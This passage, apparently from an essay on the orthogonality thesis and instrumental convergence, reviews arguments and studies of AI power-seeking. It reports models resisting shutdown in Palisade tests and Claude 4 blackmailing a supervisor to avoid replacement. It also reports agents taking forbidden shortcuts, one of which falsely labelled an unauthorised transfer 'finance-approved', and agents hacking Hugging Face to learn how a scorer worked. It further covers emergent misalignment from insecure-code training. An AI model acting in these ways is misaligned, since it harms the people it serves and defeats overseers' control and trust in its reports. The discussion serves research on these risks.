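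If the argument is right, it removes one route to catastrophe, in which someone gives a finished superintelligence a terrible goal. Armstrong's oracle is a version of this route, since any agent can ask it for advice. The argument also implies that we should study training, because an agent with built-in habits gets whatever goals it has during training.

### Would competition weed out silly goals?

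The pseudonymous writer lumpenspace makes a more ambitious argument in *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026). Lumpenspace concedes that strange minds are possible and that intelligence doesn't guarantee human morality, but disputes that an AI that keeps improving itself will remain devoted to some trivial goal it picked up in training. On this argument, agents that value intelligence and having options for their own sake should outcompete agents that want paperclips.

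This is because a trivial goal takes resources to maintain. A paperclip maker has to keep its idea of a paperclip coherent as its understanding of physics changes, and resist changes to itself that would make it more competitive but less interested in paperclips. Suppose agents that value intelligence for its own sake grow by 10% a year, while paperclip makers grow by only 9% because of this extra work. If both start at the same size, the agents that value intelligence will be more than 9,000 times as large after a thousand years.

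But a patient paperclip maker might avoid most of the disadvantages. It could gather energy and build better computers just as its rivals do, and decide what counts as a paperclip only when it is ready to make them. lumpenspace accepts that an agent can use science and resources as means without valuing them for their own sake, but doubts that such an agent would stay coherent through repeated changes to its mind and its world. lumpenspace may be right, but nobody has measured how large the disadvantage would be.

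Competition may not favour intelligence either. A commenter cited ants, which are very successful because they suit their environments. Small AI programs that copied themselves using few resources and changed quickly might likewise do better than a few brilliant ones. lumpenspace replied that ants aren't competing with us for control of the future, and that we could change their environment faster than they could adapt. This reply is fair if intelligence brings that much control.

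The argument also depends on continued competition. A paperclip maker that grew quickly might defeat all its rivals and then prevent new ones from appearing. lumpenspace regards this as the crux, and argues that the winner would still have to repair itself, control its descendants and anticipate new threats. Those tasks require intelligence, but a paperclip maker would have reason to be intelligent even if it valued intelligence only as a way to get more paperclips.

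One critic objected that the essay doesn't refute anything defenders of orthogonality believe. Both the weak and strong forms of Yudkowsky's claim are about what someone with a deep understanding of intelligence could design from scratch. Neither implies that every goal would do equally well in a competition, an idea the critic thought was obviously false. lumpenspace answered that the essay was about the strong form, and that the disagreement was over whether the thesis applies only where there are no competitors.

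The critic is right about Yudkowsky's claim. An agent could be no more complicated than its goal requires and still lose to agents with other goals, just as a well-made bicycle loses to a motorbike. But people sometimes imagine an AI that begins with a silly goal and keeps it as it becomes superintelligent, and orthogonality doesn't establish that this will happen. They also need an argument that the agent would preserve its goal, such as the one Southan, Ward and Semler dispute.

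If the selection argument succeeded, it would be bad news for us. Agents that wanted capability for its own sake might never have enough of it, unlike an agent that only wanted to cure a hundred diseases. We would no longer have to rely on the usefulness of resources to infer that they would seek them, because competition would have selected agents that want resources. lumpenspace doesn't think peaceful coexistence with humans is likely. Competition would make paperclip maximizers less likely, but it would give defenders of Goal Pursuit a new argument.

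### Can an AI choose what to think about without human values?

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that separating intelligence from values would make intelligence useless, because an agent has far too many possible plans to examine them all. In his chess example, about 30 possible moves per turn over 60 turns give 30⁶⁰, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸, sequences. A 500-word answer from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take 10²⁰⁰⁰ forms. Any intelligent agent therefore needs to ignore nearly everything, and it uses its values to decide what to pay attention to.

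Heylighen argues that values and knowledge evolved together in animals. The bitter taste that makes an animal spit out a berry is both a judgement that the berry is bad and a prediction that it will make the animal ill. Large language models get their sense of relevance by learning to predict human writing, so they absorb human values along with human knowledge. If you ask one to design a paperclip factory, it won't propose using people as raw material, because nothing in its training makes that a plausible next step. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to such systems.

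The first part of this argument is convincing. An agent does need some way to decide what matters, and a rule for scoring finished outcomes isn't enough. But the values that guide those decisions don't have to be moral. Chess programs play far better than people without examining 10⁸⁸ sequences, because they are good at judging which positions are likely to lead to a win. Those judgements involve many values, all of them about chess. A paperclip maker could similarly learn to notice whatever is relevant to making paperclips.

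The second part is more plausible for current language models, since they learned from human writing. But people write about theft, revenge and war, and a model has to predict what a murderer might say in order to continue a crime novel. Training teaches it about many sets of values, and the context affects which of them guide its answer. Further training can also change how it behaves, sometimes in unexpected ways, as emergent misalignment shows.

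Heylighen himself describes an AI that tries to save a user's job by looking for material to blackmail the user's boss. He expects developers to prevent such obvious wrongs with guardrails, meaning training that teaches the AI to refuse or avoid certain actions. But if only ethically plausible steps occurred to a language model, it's hard to see why blackmail would need a guardrail.

He also argues that no agent could remove every obstacle to its goal, because it could never list them all. A paperclip factory might face termites, lightning, software bugs and nesting birds as well as people. This is a good argument against the idea of an AI with a complete plan for every possibility. But people often remove particular obstacles without listing the others, and an AI that noticed only that someone was about to switch it off wouldn't need to consider other obstacles before trying to stop them.

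If Heylighen is right about language models, developers begin with systems that have something like ordinary human values, which would count against Alignment Difficulty. How much it would count depends on whether those values continue to guide the systems when developers train them to complete long tasks, and we can't determine that from his argument about the number of possible plans.

### Do skill and goals come from the same training?

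Ben Garfinkel doubts what he calls the process orthogonality thesis, the claim that making a system capable and giving it goals are separate processes. He thinks most changes to a system affect both what it can do and what it is trying to do, so we can't draw a clean line between the two kinds of change. A thermostat doesn't first become good at controlling temperature and then acquire the goal of keeping a room warm. Natural selection didn't produce human intelligence and then add human motives. An agent that learns a video game by reinforcement learning gets better at playing as it comes to behave more like something that is trying to win.

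He accepts that the processes can be separated to some extent. A minus sign in the right place might have turned IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, into a program that played to lose. It would probably have been worse at losing than at winning, but it could still have been quite good.

Someone objected that much of the progress behind systems like Deep Blue came from faster computers, which can serve any goal, and that DeepMind had used the same general methods to train agents on many Atari games. Garfinkel agreed that better hardware and algorithms help with many goals, but pointed out that each new agent trained with them still develops its skills and goals together.

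The disagreement matters because, if the two processes were separate, developers could build an extremely capable system before they knew how to give it good goals. If the processes usually happen together, developers will be dealing with goals all along. A cleaning robot that prefers breaking plates to washing them isn't a capable cleaning robot, and nobody will want to buy it, so developers would have both an incentive and an opportunity to correct it.

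But an agent's skills and goals can develop together and the goal can still be wrong. The CoinRun agent learned the wrong goal while it was learning to run and jump. The plate-breaking robot is easy to catch because its goal interferes with its work, but a goal that causes trouble only outside training is harder to catch.

Language models also seem to be an intermediate case, in which the training of skills and conduct is only partly separate. The first stage of training, on human writing, isn't neutral, as Heylighen emphasises, and the second, on people's judgements, can improve skills as well as conduct. Still, developers can train the same first-stage model to be a polite assistant or a rude one.

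Garfinkel also warns that "goal" may be a loose way of summarising behaviour. It's often useful to describe a cat as trying to get fed, but he doubts there is a definite answer to what all of the cat's goals are. If AI systems are similar, there won't always be an answer to which single goal a system has or whether it changed, but we can still ask how the system behaves in situations its developers care about.

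### Aaronson's "Pretty Large Angle"

In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson rejects the practical version of the orthogonality thesis and says he believes at most in the "Pretty Large Angle Thesis". He accepts that a superintelligence could care only about paperclips, just as some brilliant people care mostly about heroin. But he thinks that among the agents people are likely to encounter, intelligence and good goals usually go together to some degree, and that separating them normally takes some effort.

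His main evidence is the moral effect of education, which he credits with helping to abolish slavery and emancipate women. *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, written by a moral realist, begins by quoting this argument, but the argument doesn't depend on moral realism, because it is about what education tends to do.

One objection to Aaronson's argument is that education works on human beings, who usually care about others already. A child who learns what slavery was like may be horrified because she can already sympathise with the slaves. Someone with no sympathy might learn the same facts and become interested in the profits. To apply the argument to AI, we have to assume that the AI already has something like that sympathy, or that it can acquire it by learning from human writing.

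Aaronson also treats the Second World War as a test of the thesis. The Allies had most of the best scientists, and he thinks this was partly because a more moral side attracts more thoughtful people. The example shows at most that governments do worse when they drive out talented people. It's weak evidence that talent made those people good, and the Allies included Stalin's Soviet Union.

Even if Aaronson is right, "pretty large angle" is too vague to establish how strongly intelligence and good goals are correlated. In statistics, we can treat a correlation as the cosine of an angle, so 90 degrees means no correlation. At 80 degrees the correlation would be about 0.17, and intelligence would account for only 3% of the variation in the goodness of agents' goals. At 60 degrees the correlation would be 0.5, and intelligence would account for 25%. Aaronson doesn't estimate the angle, and even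 with the larger correlation, many intelligent agents could have terrible goals.

Aaronson nevertheless raises a point that defenders of the argument for catastrophe have to address. In a later post about Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he calls orthogonality one of the crucial underpinnings of their case. But the possibility reading can't answer his claim, which is only that intelligence helps.

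### The claim worth arguing about

Most of these claims are either hard to connect to the risk or hard to test. Yudkowsky's no-extra-difficulty form is a serious claim about possible minds, and it matters if we hope that AIs with bad goals will be incompetent, but we can't infer from it how often people will build them. Taylor's obliqueness thesis is plausible, but she leaves open how far values will move and in which direction. The selection argument is about competition among agents that can already rewrite themselves, so we can't use it to predict what the first of them will want.

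A slightly modified version of Garfinkel's question is the most useful. Even if skills and goals develop together, does the training that makes AI systems more capable also tend to give them the goals their developers intend? A defender of the argument for catastrophe could claim that it often doesn't, unless developers make a separate, successful effort to instill those goals. This claim is weaker than independence because it allows intelligence and goals to affect each other, but much stronger than possibility because it is about the methods people use.

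People can disagree about this claim for good reasons. Thorstad's optimism about misgeneralisation and Heylighen's argument about human writing count against it, while Pan and colleagues' experiments with badly specified goals count in its favour.

The claim would directly support Carlsmith's premise of Alignment Difficulty. Suppose 10% of the AI systems developers train today have seriously bad goals. If that falls to 1% as systems become more capable, there may be few dangerous ones by the time any could take over. If it stays at 10%, there will be many more, and if bad goals also become harder to detect, developers will have more trouble keeping those systems out of use. A defender's argument still works if the figure falls, as long as it falls too slowly.

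## What do tests on trained AI models show about each reading?

Tests on trained models can help show whether training gives capable systems the goals their developers intend, but in 2023 there was little such evidence. Hadshar interviewed six researchers who worked on existential risk from AI, and most considered the evidence for misaligned power-seeking at least somewhat speculative. She judged the conceptual arguments and formal proofs strong but the empirical evidence limited, and she knew of no public example of an AI system seeking power because its goals were misaligned. One interviewee thought systems at the time weren't goal-directed enough to behave this way.

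In early experiments, larger language models and those with more training on human feedback were more likely to write that they wanted power or wanted to avoid being shut down. These statements were the closest thing to evidence at the time, but researchers have since designed tests aimed directly at instrumental convergence.

### What models write about power

*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He et al., 2025) tests whether language models trained by reinforcement learning are more likely than others to pursue instrumental goals. Its benchmark, InstrumentalEval, has 76 tasks about evading shutdown, hacking, self-copying, deception, hiding unwanted behaviour and pretending to be aligned. A second model judges whether the tested model's written reply to each task shows the behaviour. In one task, the model is helping to organise a climate conference and learns that influential sceptics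 may disrupt it. The prompt asks for its plans, including any steps "that humans may not immediately notice", which comes close to asking for the behaviour being tested.

Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, found that a short added instruction could greatly change how often a model gave instrumental replies. One version of Qwen3 gave them 81.69% of the time when told to finish its objective without interruption and keep control of the resources it needed, but 2.82% of the time when told to be open and accept being overridden. Because the model can be steered either way, these figures don't show which behavior it is more disposed toward.

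So the test supports one part of Bostrom's inference, that capable agents will notice when power would be useful. It is much weaker evidence for Goal Pursuit, because a model that only writes a reply isn't pursuing anything.

Comparing versions of one model is more informative. If rewarding models for success made them seek power in general, the rate of instrumental replies should rise as that training continues. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, gave the 76 tasks to 16 versions of the open model OLMo-3-7B-Think, saved before, during and after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as maths and coding. The rate was 25.0% in the earliest version, rose to 46.1% early in reinforcement learning, and fell to 11.8% by the end.

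Between the earliest model and the final one, instrumental replies appeared on three tasks and disappeared on 13. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a fall at least this lopsided would happen about 1% of the time. The rate of instrumental replies also fell in a larger model from the same family, which started at 35.5% and ended at 22.4%.

The size of the early rise is much less certain. When Alparslan and colleagues had a second model judge the replies, the two judges agreed on only 55% of them at the peak, compared with 88% at the end. The fall may also be an artifact of the limit on reply length, since a model that had learned to reason at greater length might have run out of room before proposing anything.

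Still, these results count against the idea that more training for reward always means more power-seeking. They don't count against Goal Realization, which doesn't imply that resources or survival would help solve a short maths problem. They also aren't evidence about models trained to run a business for a year, where money and continued operation would help.

### Turning models off

Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI agents, asked thirteen models to solve a series of maths problems. Partway through, each model learned that asking for the next problem would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it answered later problems anyway. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

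Schlatter and colleagues then told the models to comply with shutdown requests. The rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When they made clear that the models should comply even if this interfered with their task, Grok 4's rate was still 67%. It fell to 2% when they told Grok 4 that this instruction took priority over all others.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team thought the original instructions were ambiguous. The models had been told to finish the problems and to let themselves be shut down, but not which mattered more. When the team told three leading models that shutdown took priority and exactly how to comply, the resistance disappeared. It stayed at zero even when the team told the models that a more capable system would replace them. The models also always complied when the shutdown request came after they had finished the problems.

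The last result fits LeCun's point that the coffee robot has no reason to survive once it has brought the coffee. A student who keeps writing after the teacher calls time probably wants to finish the exam, not to stay in the classroom. Palisade similarly concludes that current training seems to produce models that "go hard" at tasks, which makes them harder to interrupt.

The two groups therefore disagree less than they seem to. If DeepMind's explanation is right, the tests give us no reason to think that these models value survival for its own sake. But instrumental convergence doesn't require that. The list of maths problems seems to have given the models a reason to avoid shutdown, as fetching the coffee does for the robot in Russell's example. The resistance stops when people give clearer orders, but the models may still have had an instrumental reason to resist and given more weight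 to the orders.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* points out that the test involved no significant harm. Resisting shutdown to finish some maths problems is very different from accepting the disempowerment of humanity, so the tests support Goal Pursuit for one task but are not evidence for or against Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. The paper also points out that most of the resistance remaining after the instructions changed came from Grok 4, but all three of the most capable models resisted at first. DeepMind's team found that Gemini 2.5 Pro often considered whether the shutdown notice was part of the puzzle, so some of the resistance may have been a mistake about what people wanted.

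Some behaviour is harder to explain by an unfinished task. In a test by Anthropic, Claude 4 learned from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down, and it blackmailed him. Anthropic later found that most of the models it tested still used blackmail when they had been given no specific goal and their replacement would share their goals. Its researchers couldn't tell how much of this came from a desire to survive, from bad reasoning about the company's interests, or from suspicion of the set-up.

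Models might also resist shutdown because they imitate people. Fortune (2026) covered University of California research in which models acted to preserve other models, and did so more often when they knew that other models were present. They may have learned this from human data, since people protect their families and sometimes strangers. If so, the behaviour could be dangerous without being evidence for instrumental convergence, because the models would be copying people in their training data whether or not survival served their goals.

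### When the permitted route is blocked

Testing whether usefulness itself affects what models do requires varying it while holding other things fixed. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) did this with ten models working as agents on computers. Each of the seven tasks had an official procedure and a shortcut that the rules usually forbade. In one, an agent had to keep a budget shortfall from slowing down a service, and could take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. The study scored agents by what they did to the system, not by what they said.

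Agents took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did it. Changing one condition at a time had these effects:

| Condition | How often agents took the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Forbidden, official route open | 4 of 210 runs (2%) |
| Forbidden, official route open, task described as critical | No change |
| Forbidden, official route blocked | 37 of 210 runs (18%) |
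| Permitted and useful | About 8% |
| Permitted but useless | Under 1% |

The last two rows are good evidence that agents took the shortcut partly because it was useful. But Thorstad's point that agents may forgo useful means also holds, since the agents followed the rules in 82% of the runs where breaking them was the only way to succeed.

A low rate isn't necessarily safe. An agent with an independent 4 in 210 chance of breaking the rules on each task would have about an 85% chance of doing so at least once in a hundred tasks. But the behaviour was easy to reduce. In a small follow-up with the two Gemini models, agents took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when the official route was blocked. Reminding them of the policy cut this to 4 of 18, and so did giving them an approved way to report that they were stuck.

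Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues say that their results don't by themselves confirm the instrumental convergence thesis. Some of the shortcuts had little to do with survival or resources, and all the tasks were short office tasks. The results show that agents use means that suit their current task, which doesn't establish that agents with very different final goals all seek the same means. The agents also tended to try the official route first, and the researchers found no direct evidence that any of them planned strategically against its users.

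A more serious case occurred outside this kind of controlled test. In July 2026, during an evaluation of hacking skills, about 700 OpenAI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written after its investigators spent six days at OpenAI, concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

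This is the closest real event to the coffee robot. The agents' narrow goal gave them a reason to break into the systems of a company that had nothing to do with setting that goal. The incident is stronger evidence for Goal Pursuit than the benchmarks are, because the target was real. It doesn't establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, since finding out how a scorer works doesn't require permanent control over anyone. The evaluation also asked for hacking, so it's hard to say how often agents doing other work would go as far.

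### What GPT-4o told Thorstad

Sceptics also appeal to models' answers. Thorstad asked GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. After it listed sensible strategies, he asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research, as in Russell's example. It answered no, on the grounds that its goal would be to save lives and end suffering without causing unnecessary harm. This is a fair reply to the idea of a superintelligence that takes every instruction literally, because the answer matched what he would have wanted, though he had not spelled it out.

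But his question described a monstrous plan and asked whether the model would consider it. A model could give the right answer because it cares about people, or because it has learned to answer such questions that way. The model he tested also had nothing to gain by giving everyone tumours and no means of doing so. We would learn more from giving an agent the goal, some tools and an obstacle, as Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues did.

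In 69 of the 83 cases where the audit confirmed a shortcut, the agent had opened the policy, or another document setting out its limits, before acting. The agent may not have understood what it opened, but ignorance of the rules probably doesn't explain most of these cases. One agent took another team's credits without authorisation and described the transfer as "finance-approved". That agent might well have said no if Thorstad had asked whether it would take money without permission.

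The same caution applies to evidence on the other side. A model that writes a plan for avoiding shutdown on InstrumentalEval may never act on it. Anyone who dismisses Qwen3's score of 81.69% as play-acting should also give little weight to GPT-4o's refusal.

### Bad values that spread

Another experiment on GPT-4o bears on orthogonality. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained it further on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote computer code with security holes and didn't tell the user. On a selected set of open questions unrelated to code, the model then gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time. For example, it said that AI should enslave humans and gave malicious advice. The original model almost never did this.

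When the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class, the resulting model didn't become misaligned in this way, so the code alone didn't cause the change. It seems to have come from what the examples implied about the assistant that wrote them. Similarly, if you discover that a new colleague secretly puts security holes in your software, you will probably stop trusting his advice on other things too.

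Later researchers found the same pattern in models trained on bad medical advice or risky financial advice. Anthropic's researchers found that models that learned to cheat on coding tasks during training also became more likely to deceive people and sabotage safety research. Telling the models during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting largely prevented this, much as saying the code was for a security class had in Betley's experiment.

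These results count against the idea that goals combine freely, so that a developer could change one and leave the rest alone, at least in models trained on human writing. A change in how the model wrote code also changed what it said about human freedom. The results also count against Miles's suggestion that an AI's goals are like a random draw from an enormous space, because the results of training fall into recognisable clusters. They fit the part of Taylor's obliqueness thesis that denies a clean separation between what a mind knows and what it values.

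These experiments don't refute the possibility reading. The model trained on the security-class examples wrote insecure code and still gave decent answers elsewhere, so even this combination is achievable. The independence reading is also largely unaffected, because the experiments link some values to others, not to intelligence.

The results give little support to the hope that intelligence will produce good values. GPT-4o had learned from a huge amount of human writing, including most of what people have written about ethics, yet training it on 6,000 examples of bad code made it sometimes endorse slavery. It could still write fluently and reason about people. If anything, the experiment supports the possibility reading, since a model with much the same knowledge and skills can have much worse values. But about 80% of its answers on those questions were still acceptable, so it looks more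 like a model with an inconsistent character than an agent with a stable bad goal.

Links between values can also make training mistakes more serious. A developer who accidentally rewards cheating on coding tests may get a model that also lies about its work, rather than one that only cheats on the tests, as would happen if each value were separate. Good values may also spread. Researchers at OpenAI found that a few hundred examples of good behaviour were enough to undo most of the damage in a model whose bad behaviour had spread in this way. But they already knew that the model needed correcting, and a developer might not know this about a model that misbehaves only in untested situations.
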